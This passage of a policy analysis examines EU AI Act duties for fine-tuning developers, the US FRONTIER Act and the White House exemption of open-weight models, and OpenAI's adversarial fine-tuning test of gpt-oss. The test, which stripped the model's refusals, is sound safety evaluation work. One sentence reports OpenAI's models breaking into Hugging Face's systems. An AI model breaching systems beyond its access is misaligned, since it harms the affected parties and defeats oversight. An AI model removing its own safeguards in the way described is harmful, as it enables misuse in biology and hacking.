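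Distillation is an easier case because the guidelines let a developer leave out the compute used to train the teacher. A company that trains a general-purpose student model from scratch on a teacher's outputs is therefore the provider of its own model, and the one-third test doesn't apply.

### Entering the systemic-risk class

If the original model was in the systemic-risk class and the fine-tuning developer has become a provider, the guidelines presume that the modified model has the same high-impact capabilities. The new provider must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. Using 4 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the 10^26 FLOP model would have this result.

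The guidelines' section on fine-tuning developers doesn't cover cases where the original model was below the systemic-risk threshold. The Act's general presumption of systemic risk still applies to any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total, and the guidelines count the compute used to train any reused weights toward that total. If a company adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24, it exceeds one third of the original compute and becomes a provider. The total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new model also enters the systemic-risk class.

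But a smaller addition can take a model past 10^25 FLOP without making anyone its provider. If the company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to the same model, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the addition is only 31% of the original compute. The original developer never had to assess systemic risks, because its model was below the threshold. The fine-tuning developer doesn't have to either, because it isn't a provider under the indicator. This gap exists for originals trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, since adding one third to 7.5 × 10^24 gives exactly 10^25.

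Pistillo and Villalobos warned in February 2025 of this kind of loophole, in which a developer fine-tunes an existing model with less compute than the threshold, even though the original training and the fine-tuning together exceed it. The Commission could argue that moving a model into the systemic-risk class is a significant change whatever the ratio, since one third is only an indicator. That argument seems sound, but a company reading the guidelines in good faith might not expect it.

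### What the new provider has to do

When a fine-tuning developer becomes a provider, its technical documentation has to cover only the changes it made to the model. Its copyright policy and public data summary have to cover only the data it used to make those changes. In the second case above, the company would have to summarise its 4 trillion tokens of science and code but not the original developer's 10 trillion. A fine-tuning developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the developer's licence qualifies for the open-source exemption, it needs only the copyright policy and the data summary.

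The original developer keeps its duties for the original model. In *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the law firm Slaughter and May points out that both the original developer and the fine-tuning developer may have to comply. Dividing the duties this way works well for training data because each company describes the data it chose.

It works less well for risk, because a developer can't test a modification by itself. Any dangerous ability belongs to the finished model. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), the Commission's proposal from that spring, therefore required a new provider of a systemic-risk model to assess the modified model's risks afresh, using any available information about the original.

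The final guidelines omit that sentence. They simply require the new provider to meet the systemic-risk duties, and the passage limiting duties to the modification mentions only documentation, copyright and data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes modifiers' duties as limited to the modification, whereas according to artificialintelligenceact.eu the guidelines impose all the systemic-risk duties. The second interpretation is more convincing because the Commission bases those duties on the modified model's risk, which it expects to differ significantly from the original model's.

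Under that reading, the new provider could still reuse the original developer's test results where the change is unlikely to have affected them, but it may have trouble getting them. The original developer must share documentation with companies that build the model into their systems, and it isn't clear that this duty extends to a company that fine-tunes the model and only republishes the weights.

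### When the original developer trains the model again

The one-third test never applies to a model's original developer. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run and includes anything the developer later does to the model or has someone else do on its behalf. The model is therefore still legally the same model even if the developer uses more compute on later training than on the original run.

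The Commission takes this approach because a company might train a model, shrink it, merge it with another version and train it again, with no obvious point at which one model ends and another begins. The developer's duties still apply for the model's whole lifecycle. It must keep its documentation current and, for a model with systemic risk, continue to assess the risks.

The original developer's later compute also counts towards the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A company that trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then adds another 2.5 × 10^24 passes the threshold and must notify the Commission. Probably no one has to notify the Commission if an unrelated developer uses the same amount of extra compute to train the published weights further.

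When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an API, it can be unclear whether the customer or the company hosting the model is modifying it. The guidelines leave this to case-by-case assessment and suggest that control of the weights may be important, so the host might count as the modifier even though the customer chose the data. A developer that fine-tunes downloaded weights controls them, and is responsible for its change if the change is large enough. An open developer may therefore be responsible for fewer of other people's changes than a closed developer that sells fine-tuning as a service.

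### When the original developer excludes the EU

A developer can also try to avoid becoming a provider by keeping its model out of the EU. If it supplies the model to a company outside the EU, and that company builds the model into a product it sells in the EU, the developer is normally still the provider. It avoids this only if it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use within other companies' products.

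If it has, the company selling the product becomes the model's provider even if it hasn't changed any weights, so the one-third test is irrelevant here. Nothing in the guidelines limits the company's duties to a modification, so it may have to document training that it didn't carry out and may know little about.

It isn't clear how an open model can be effectively excluded from the EU. A licence that forbids EU use might not be unequivocal enough if the files remain available to everyone. Such a licence would also fail the conditions for the open-source exemption, which require that anyone can use the model, so a company that brought the model into the EU would need the full documentation.

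### How the spring 2025 proposal differed

The Commission never published a formal draft of the guidelines. The April 2025 consultation instead contained a "Preliminary Approach", as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. That approach would have counted many more fine-tuning developers as providers.

| | April 2025 proposal | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
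| Ordinary models | Modification above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Modification above a third of the original's compute |
| Models with systemic risk | Modification above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Modification above a third of the original's compute |
| Ordinary original, total above 10^25 FLOP | Systemic-risk duties if the modifier knew or should have known the original's compute | No separate rule for modifiers |
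| Large changes by the original developer | Could produce a distinct model | Always the same model |

Under the April proposal, a company that fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model in the first case on about 7 billion tokens would have become a provider. The July guidelines raised that threshold to 5 trillion tokens, about 700 times as many. The 3 × 10^25 FLOP change in the third case would have been ten times the April threshold for systemic-risk models. The April proposal would also have closed the gap for models that pass 10^25 FLOP in two stages.

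The change to a relative test therefore helped both small fine-tuning developers and companies making very large changes to the largest models. The case for helping the first group is much stronger, because a company that can spend $21 million on computing can also afford to test the modified model.

### Is compute the right dividing line?

The Commission concedes that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It chose compute because developers, including the many small ones that need to check whether the rules apply to them, can estimate it fairly easily. In April the AI Office called compute the best available measure for legal certainty and considered capability tests too immature to replace it. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, doubts that training compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for judging risk.

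The clearest problem with the one-third rule is cheap fine-tuning. Someone can remove a model's refusals for a few dollars, and this may matter more for safety than training the model on trillions of tokens of additional scientific text. Under the guidelines' wording, removing refusals could be a significant change in systemic risk, but the one-third indicator suggests it is not. In April, the AI Office assumed, without giving evidence, that no downstream developer had yet made a modification that significantly changed systemic risk.

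One alternative is to classify changes by type. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that treats system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, but substantial fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback and jailbreaking as substantial. This would cover removing a model's refusals, however little compute that takes. It would also cover a great many individuals, and those who wanted to cause harm would be unlikely to write the documentation first. Its main benefit would be to make businesses that publish such models accountable for them.

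Another option is to measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to the same questions. Compute would then be one of several cheaper proxies, which researchers would first have to check against measured changes. This approach fits the idea of a significant change better, but a small developer would have to pay for extensive testing just to learn that it had no duties. It would also still need a threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues find no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one, and they leave that decision to policymakers.

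The Commission chose one third because it expects a change of that size to be significant, but the guidelines cite no experiment to support the figure. In the three model families that Pistillo and Villalobos plotted, fine-tuning always used less than 10% of the training compute. On that limited evidence, one third is well above typical fine-tuning.

The Commission's argument for a relative threshold is also incomplete. The Commission points out that training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat large models more strictly. That justifies adjusting the threshold for the number of parameters, but the one-third rule also adjusts for the amount of original training data. If one 20-billion-parameter model was trained on 2 trillion tokens and another of the same size on 20 trillion, a developer can fine-tune the second on ten times as much data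 before becoming a provider. This might be reasonable if a heavily trained model is harder to change, but the Commission doesn't make that argument in the guidelines.

The claim that the one-third rule provides legal certainty is weaker when the original model's training compute is secret. The AI Office can demand the figure from the original developer, but a fine-tuning developer can't. Even a published figure may be wrong. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the compute-based regimes it reviews has an independent technical way to verify reported training compute.

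The Commission's best argument for the rule is that it affects very few firms, as the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might exceed it. Almost everyone who fine-tunes one of these models doesn't have to meet the provider duties, so there's little basis for claiming that the rule burdens them.

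The complaint that the rule asks too little has more basis. The Commission justifies the duties above the one-third threshold partly by saying that an original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect systemic risk. This implies that original developers should foresee the effects of smaller changes. The original developer of a model with systemic risk does keep some of that responsibility, because it must assess the risks before release. But nobody has to test a smaller model for dangerous abilities before or after fine-tuning.

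The Commission describes the test as primarily forward-looking, and heavier use of reinforcement learning could take more developers past the one-third threshold. Developers can also improve results without approaching the threshold by letting a model work for longer when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute-threshold regime imposes duties based on the computing used at that stage.

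### Reviews since 2025

The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as it gains experience and the technology changes, and it can amend or withdraw them. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Secondary legislation could raise the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold, which would also raise the fallback for systemic-risk models. If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, the fallback would be 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company in the third case would have no provider duties even if it didn't know the original model's compute.

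The one-third ratio appears unchanged. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (April 2026) gives it as the current threshold for companies that build AI agents on other developers' models. The amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 mostly concern high-risk systems, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* lists no changes for fine-tuning developers. The Commission hasn't published a full list of the companies that received its first information requests, so it isn't publicly known whether it has yet treated anyone as a provider for modifying someone else's model.

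## Washington in 2026: the FRONTIER Act and the exemption of open models from federal testing

Members of Congress and the White House both worked on rules for the most capable AI models in 2026, but they treated open weights differently. A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, has no exemption for open models and lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new safety report. The White House reportedly left open-weight models out of its pre-release testing programme. By early December, neither the bill nor the programme bound any developer, because Congress hadn't passed the bill and the tests were voluntary.

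### From discussion draft to bill

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The 269-page draft covered research, education and jobs as well as frontier models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors split it up because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight committees. The safety rules became the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July.

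According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft's safety duties closely followed the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The July bill keeps most of that structure. Developers would have to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, and the larger ones would also need a safety framework and outside audits. The differences that matter most for open models are in the definitions.

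### Whose compute counts in the federal bill

The bill covers general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The bill as introduced prints the threshold as "10✖26", evidently a typesetting error, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives 10^26.

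This is almost the same clause that makes California's SB 53 unclear about whose original training run counts. The federal bill gives less support to the view that only a company's own compute matters because, like the Illinois law, it omits California's reference to the computing power that "the person has used". A company that spends $70 on fine-tuning an open frontier model might therefore be a frontier developer, though it could still argue that it hasn't "trained" a model "using" 10^26 operations when someone else used nearly all of them.

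The June draft was easier on such companies. It counted the original training run and whatever "the developer of such model applies to such model", which seems to cover only a developer's work on its own model. It also exempted companies with annual revenue of $50 million or less. The July bill replaced the quoted wording with California's "preceding foundation model" language and dropped the revenue minimum for the basic duties.

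The sponsors may not have meant to include small fine-tuning developers. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the bill focuses on the largest developers, and his cosponsor Scott Franklin refers to a handful of companies. But the text has no such limit. The omission is more serious than in California, where only large frontier developers can face civil penalties, because under the federal bill any frontier developer could owe up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. If the original training run counts, a start-up that published a $70 fine-tune without a transparency report could in theory owe $30 million after a month.

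### When releasing weights is a "substantial modification"

The bill defines a substantial modification by how a developer deploys a model rather than how much anyone trains it. The change must be significant and require an assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, adding a feature, and "releasing a model weight". A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days after enactment to set more detailed criteria.

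A company might start selling access to a frontier model in January and publish the weights in June. Under SB 53, it could argue that it owes no second report because the model hasn't changed. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would owe a new report if the release made a new risk assessment necessary, as it usually would if the model had relied on filters. For the largest developers, the Under Secretary could also order an extra outside assessment after such a release.

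This is an explicit but light burden on open release. It seems justified, because the public learns little about what people can do with a model's weights from a test of the model behind filters. A closed developer would have a similar duty if it started letting customers fine-tune its model. A company that publishes its weights on the first day would need only one report.

The definition of "substantial modification" works badly in the compute clause. Publishing weights adds no training compute to the total. The definition also applies only to changes to a frontier model. If someone adds 2 × 10^25 operations to a published model trained with 9 × 10^25, the definition doesn't cover the change, because the starting model is below the threshold. The extra training probably still counts, because the clause lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately.

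The word "other" complicates this, since it implies that fine-tuning is one kind of substantial modification. The summary from Trahan's office similarly counts the original run and "any subsequent substantial modification". That phrase isn't in the bill, but a court might use it to exclude a customer-service fine-tune while counting one that removed a model's refusals.

As in California, an original developer wouldn't have to report on a version of its model that a stranger deploys.

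### Size tiers based on revenue and spending

The state laws base their heavier duties on annual revenue alone, while the federal bill uses revenue and AI development spending together, measured over the previous 36 months and including affiliates.

| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours |
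| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework, annual audit, registration, summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The spending condition solves SB 53's problem with large companies outside the AI industry. A bank that fine-tuned an open frontier model would be a large frontier developer only if it also spent $1 billion on AI over three years.

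The revenue condition helps laboratories that give their models away. A laboratory that spent $3 billion but earned $40 million over three years would have only the basic duties. Its transparency report would have to list the risk assessments it made under its framework, but it wouldn't be required to have one, so it could publish a frontier model's weights without reporting any assessment of catastrophic risk. A laboratory below the revenue threshold in SB 53 can do the same under that law.

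The outside organisation would judge whether a very large developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. An open developer could presumably count the benefits of open release, such as independent research and cheaper access. It would also have to count foreseeable misuse of the copies it gave away.

The outside organisation would report at least every six months and could recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response but wouldn't have to accept the recommendations. An unfavourable report wouldn't by itself stop a developer from publishing weights. The Under Secretary could impose stricter rules through the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which the bill leaves to later regulations.

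### Incidents involving downloaded copies

A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. As in California, it wouldn't have to search for incidents.

Some open developers could still have trouble with one category of reportable incident, the "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights. It would be reportable even if nobody was hurt, whereas California requires death or injury. A permissive licence would avoid this problem, as under SB 53. But if a licence forbids removing the model's safeguards, each version with its refusals removed might count as a separate incident once the developer learned of it.

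The definition isn't limited to intruders who tamper with weights on a company's own servers, though the drafters probably had them in mind. A developer could avoid the problem by permitting every modification, but a safety law shouldn't reward developers for dropping safety terms from their licences. An exception for weights that the developer has already published would fix this. The bill's security rules already make a similar distinction by covering only "nonpublic model weights".

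### Emergency orders against a published model

The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could skip advance notice if the danger was too urgent. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding.

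An order would extend to modified versions of the model unless the order said otherwise. The bill lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, merging, pruning (removing some of the weights) and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely) as modifications. The order would also cover any model later trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, including through distillation.

However, the order would bind few of the people who hold those models. It would apply to the developer, its affiliates and their successors, and to anyone else who knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with them. Federal injunctions use similar wording and ordinarily don't bind third parties who act independently.

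If the Secretary suspended an open model that 200,000 people had downloaded, the developer would have to stop distributing it. A hosting site that knew of the order and kept serving the developer's files might be acting in participation with the developer. Someone who ran a copy at home or had independently published a fine-tuned version would not be. They could keep using their versions even though the order would nominally apply to them.

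The Secretary could issue a separate order against a fine-tuning developer only if that developer was itself a frontier developer. Counting the original training run as part of the fine-tuning developer's own training would help the Secretary meet that condition, although the same reading looks excessive when it burdens a start-up with paperwork. No reading would cover people who run the weights unchanged, since they have trained nothing.

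The power would therefore be most useful before publication. The Secretary could suspend development as well as deployment, so an order could stop a release if the government knew of the danger in time. After publication, an order would mainly limit new downloads. The same order would be harsher for a closed developer, because the government could end all use of its model within hours. Violations could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones up to 10 years in prison.

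### State laws and Trahan's rewrite

The July bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The June draft would have displaced state laws for three years, but the July bill has no time limit.

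A ban on releasing a dangerous model is not one of the three areas, so a state law like SB 1047 might survive while SB 53 did not. Yet open developers can accept disclosure much more easily than a release ban. A court could decide otherwise about SB 1047, because the bill preserves state rules on the use of AI only if they impose no duties on developers over a model's "release".

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and partly to the Science Committee, on the day Obernolte introduced it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, had wanted the committee to amend and vote on the bill that month. He also wanted to add language on containing AI systems, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Obernolte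 hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan began to rework the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

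The rewrite would also replace the ban on new state duties with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, according to a summary Trahan released on 19 November. An open developer would then have the federal duties plus any stricter state ones, instead of a single national set. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective. The more protective law isn't obvious when, for example, one has a shorter reporting deadline and the other has higher fines.

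Trahan hadn't released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it is unclear whether she will keep the clauses on compute, released weights and emergency orders. In December, states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

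### The dispute over open models in summer 2026

The White House had meanwhile been working on tests, and it sped up its safety work after Anthropic warned in April that its Mythos model was good at finding computer vulnerabilities. In June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for review. The government could get access to a model in the 30 days before its release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

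In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, one of several Chinese open models that rivalled leading American products. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) reports that the release shook investors' confidence that America's lead would last. That month Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips.

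Some officials in Washington considered restricting open-weight models, and companies across the industry objected. Supporters of open models published a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that open models are good for the long-term development of AI and help make it more secure. Nvidia had a commercial interest in the outcome because it publishes open models, called Nemotron, and sells the chips that many people need to run open models.

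Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. He has said that he opposes a ban on open models. A mandatory review could still effectively ban a particular model if the government could block its release and the developer had no safeguard that would survive publication. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it too stood to gain from its proposal.

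### What the White House exempted on 4 August

On 4 August administration officials told AI companies that open-weight models would not go through the tests. Staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI took part in the discussions, according to CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House didn't publish the framework and had no plans to do so. The public knows about the exemption only through people who spoke to journalists.

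The most specific account is by Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The framework asks for a model only if it meets all of these conditions:

- an American company made it
- it is closed and proprietary
- performance benchmarks show state-of-the-art ability in cybersecurity and hacking.

Some news reports described an exemption for American open models and others an exemption for Chinese ones, because a programme that covers only closed American models would leave out both. The expected participants were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ramkumar's sources thought that companies such as Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part, and that companies and officials might disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means.

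The exemption may not be permanent. Xinhua reports that the government might review open-weight models later if there were a breakthrough in their abilities. The published accounts don't explain how officials would notice such a breakthrough before release, when only the developer has the weights.

They also leave some cases unclear. A company might offer a model through an API for several months and then publish the weights. If the model counts as closed at first, the government could test it before the API launch, but perhaps without considering what people could do with the weights. An American company might also fine-tune a Chinese open model and keep the result private. That version would be closed and proprietary, but it isn't clear whether it would count as an American model.

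The administration defended a light approach in general terms. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and the government wanted to support American versions. He thought a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours.

Five Democratic senators cited competition with China in arguing for a different policy. On the day of the meeting, they asked Trump to work with Congress on a law that would make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. They warned against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American systems while Chinese alternatives looked cheaper and more predictable. Part of their complaint was that closed American models had to wait for the government while their open Chinese rivals didn't.

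### An earlier exemption for published weights

The Biden administration had exempted open models from a different rule in January 2025. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required export licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with 10^26 operations or more. It didn't control published weights, including those of published derivatives.

The exemption was practical because export controls are hard to apply to a file that anyone in the world can already download. Open models also affected which closed models the rule controlled. A closed model didn't need a licence if a published model had used more training compute, because restricting the closed model's export would have protected little. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it.

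The 2025 exemption is a poor precedent for the one in 2026, because an export licence for published weights comes too late to have any effect, whereas a safety test takes place before anyone has downloaded the weights.

### A burden removed or a risk left untested?

The tests would have been a fairly modest burden on open developers. They took place before release and didn't require developers to control other people's copies of a model, so they had none of the features that usually make a rule harder on open releases.

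The main burdens would have been delay and uncertainty. OpenAI held back its latest models while the administration finished the framework, according to Ramkumar, and executives considered it risky to skip the voluntary review because a safety problem might emerge later. These burdens apply to any company that takes part, but since the exemption they fall only on closed developers.

Mozilla's Krikorian points out that revoking access affects only a company's own customers. That is a reason not to make open developers promise such measures, but it doesn't justify skipping a test of what the model can do, because the test has the same value whoever uses the model.

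A better defence of the exemption relies on the gap between open and closed models. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If that still holds, the government can discover a dangerous hacking ability by testing a closed model and have some time to warn software companies before an open model has it. Three months is enough to fix many known flaws, but probably not to update the software at every hospital and water company. The estimate is also older than Kimi K3, and since it is an average, an open model could catch up sooner.

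The gap between open and closed models also makes the exemption less necessary. The programme reportedly covers only models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, so an open model well behind the best closed ones would be outside it anyway. The exemption therefore affects only open models that reach the state of the art, which is when testing before release would be most useful.

An open model may also be dangerous before it reaches the state of the art, because users can remove the safeguards that would limit a closed model with the same hacking ability. A threshold that doesn't account for this difference would be too high for open models even if the programme included them.

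The exemption probably changed little for Chinese models. Moonshot had no obvious reason to submit Kimi K3 to a voluntary American test, and the US government could download the weights and test them without Moonshot's permission, as the EU's research centre has done with other Chinese models. Testing after release can help defenders prepare, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release. The biggest loss from the exemption was the chance to test American open models before release, which their developers might have agreed to.

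## Testing an open model for what others may make of it

The White House's exemption left the testing of American open models to the companies that make them. OpenAI had already run such a test voluntarily before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers acted as attackers and fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it.

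Few developers have reported anything similar. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of the ten most-downloaded model families released between January and October 2025 and found reports of such tests only in OpenAI's. The other developers may have run tests without publishing them.

### What OpenAI tested

Developers of open models had often estimated the danger by measuring how often a model refused unsafe requests. That measures the model as released, but anyone with the weights can change it. OpenAI therefore trained gpt-oss until it refused almost no unsafe requests. It also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, and kept the altered weights private. It left out a third risk it tracks, AI systems improving themselves, because it considered gpt-oss far from dangerous in that area.

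The imagined attacker had technical skill, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

OpenAI wanted to know whether the fine-tuned model would reach "High" capability under its safety plan, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, that means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with models people could already use: its own closed model o3, which it had judged to be below High, and three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

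The results below come from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against experts or o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | Above the expert baseline of 20% | About equal to all three |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Below the expert baseline of 54%, and below o3 | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
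| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | Below the expert baseline of 36.4%, and below o3 | Clearly better than all three |
| Outside biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About equal to o3 | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | 3 points below o3 | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | 0%, the same as o3 | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and giving the model a web browser. Fine-tuning helped much less with hacking, partly because the original model had never refused those test tasks. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

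OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and they say this finding contributed to the decision to release the model.

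### How far outsiders could check the result

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) made 17 of the 22, and believes OpenAI at least partly addressed all six that METR considered most urgent.

METR could recommend only work that OpenAI could finish within 14 business days, and it didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. Its main remaining concern was that OpenAI hadn't published its criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the conclusion follows from the published scores.

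The test may also have underestimated what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, and that further training on the material OpenAI had filtered out might make the model more capable. But they didn't fine-tune the Chinese models, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

The comparison with o3 needs more caution. For biology, OpenAI tested a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. If o3's safeguards work well, an attacker gets much less from the public version than from the tested one, so publishing an equally capable model adds more risk than the scores suggest.

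### What a release adds

OpenAI's comparisons apply marginal risk, the misuse a release adds to what existing tools allow. Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging releases this way in 2024. A model that answers a dangerous question may add little if the same person could have found the answer in a library. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse, including disinformation, biological and computer attacks, and scams, and found that most hadn't clearly measured marginal risk.

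Their framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess the existing risk without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences without open models.
4. Provide evidence of the risk that releasing the weights adds.
5. Assess how hard it is to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

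The gpt-oss test does well on steps 1, 4 and 6. Wallace and colleagues describe their attacker, measure the model's abilities and list the weaknesses of their work. They do little to assess defences, such as whether suppliers of biological materials would notice an attacker.

OpenAI's tests depart furthest from the framework on step 2. Kapoor and colleagues start from a world without open models, which helps to show whether open release in general adds risk. OpenAI's baseline included the open models already available, which shows only whether one more release adds risk. That added risk can be very small simply because another company has already published a similar model.

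### When each release raises the baseline

The objection to OpenAI's baseline is that small increases in capability can add up to a dangerous level. Suppose a model would give a novice serious help if it scored 60 on some biology test, and the best open model scores 40. Seven companies then each publish a model that scores 3 points higher than the last. Each company can truthfully say it added little, but the best open model now scores 61. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

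The baseline rose while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned model generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open model available for comparison. Before OpenAI published its weights, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI's follow-up tests found them competitive with gpt-oss. The marginal risk of gpt-oss had therefore fallen, though the model had not changed. If a law considered only marginal risk, a cautious company could get permission to publish by waiting for a less cautious one to publish a comparable model first.

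A fixed limit on absolute risk solves this problem as long as everyone respects it. In the example, the seventh company would have to withhold its model even though it adds only 3 points. But once someone has published a model above the limit, withholding a similar one achieves less. It may still help, because the new model could be easier to run or make fewer mistakes, differences that test scores don't necessarily capture.

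California's SB 53 partly avoids the problem, because it doesn't count help from other AI models as publicly available information.

The 2024 review is also dated as evidence about current models. Kapoor and colleagues cited automated searches for software flaws as an example of low marginal risk two years before Anthropic warned about Mythos, and they expected the risk to change as models and defences improved. Because open models are only months behind closed ones, a developer needs to measure the risk again for each release.

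### The changes that compute thresholds miss

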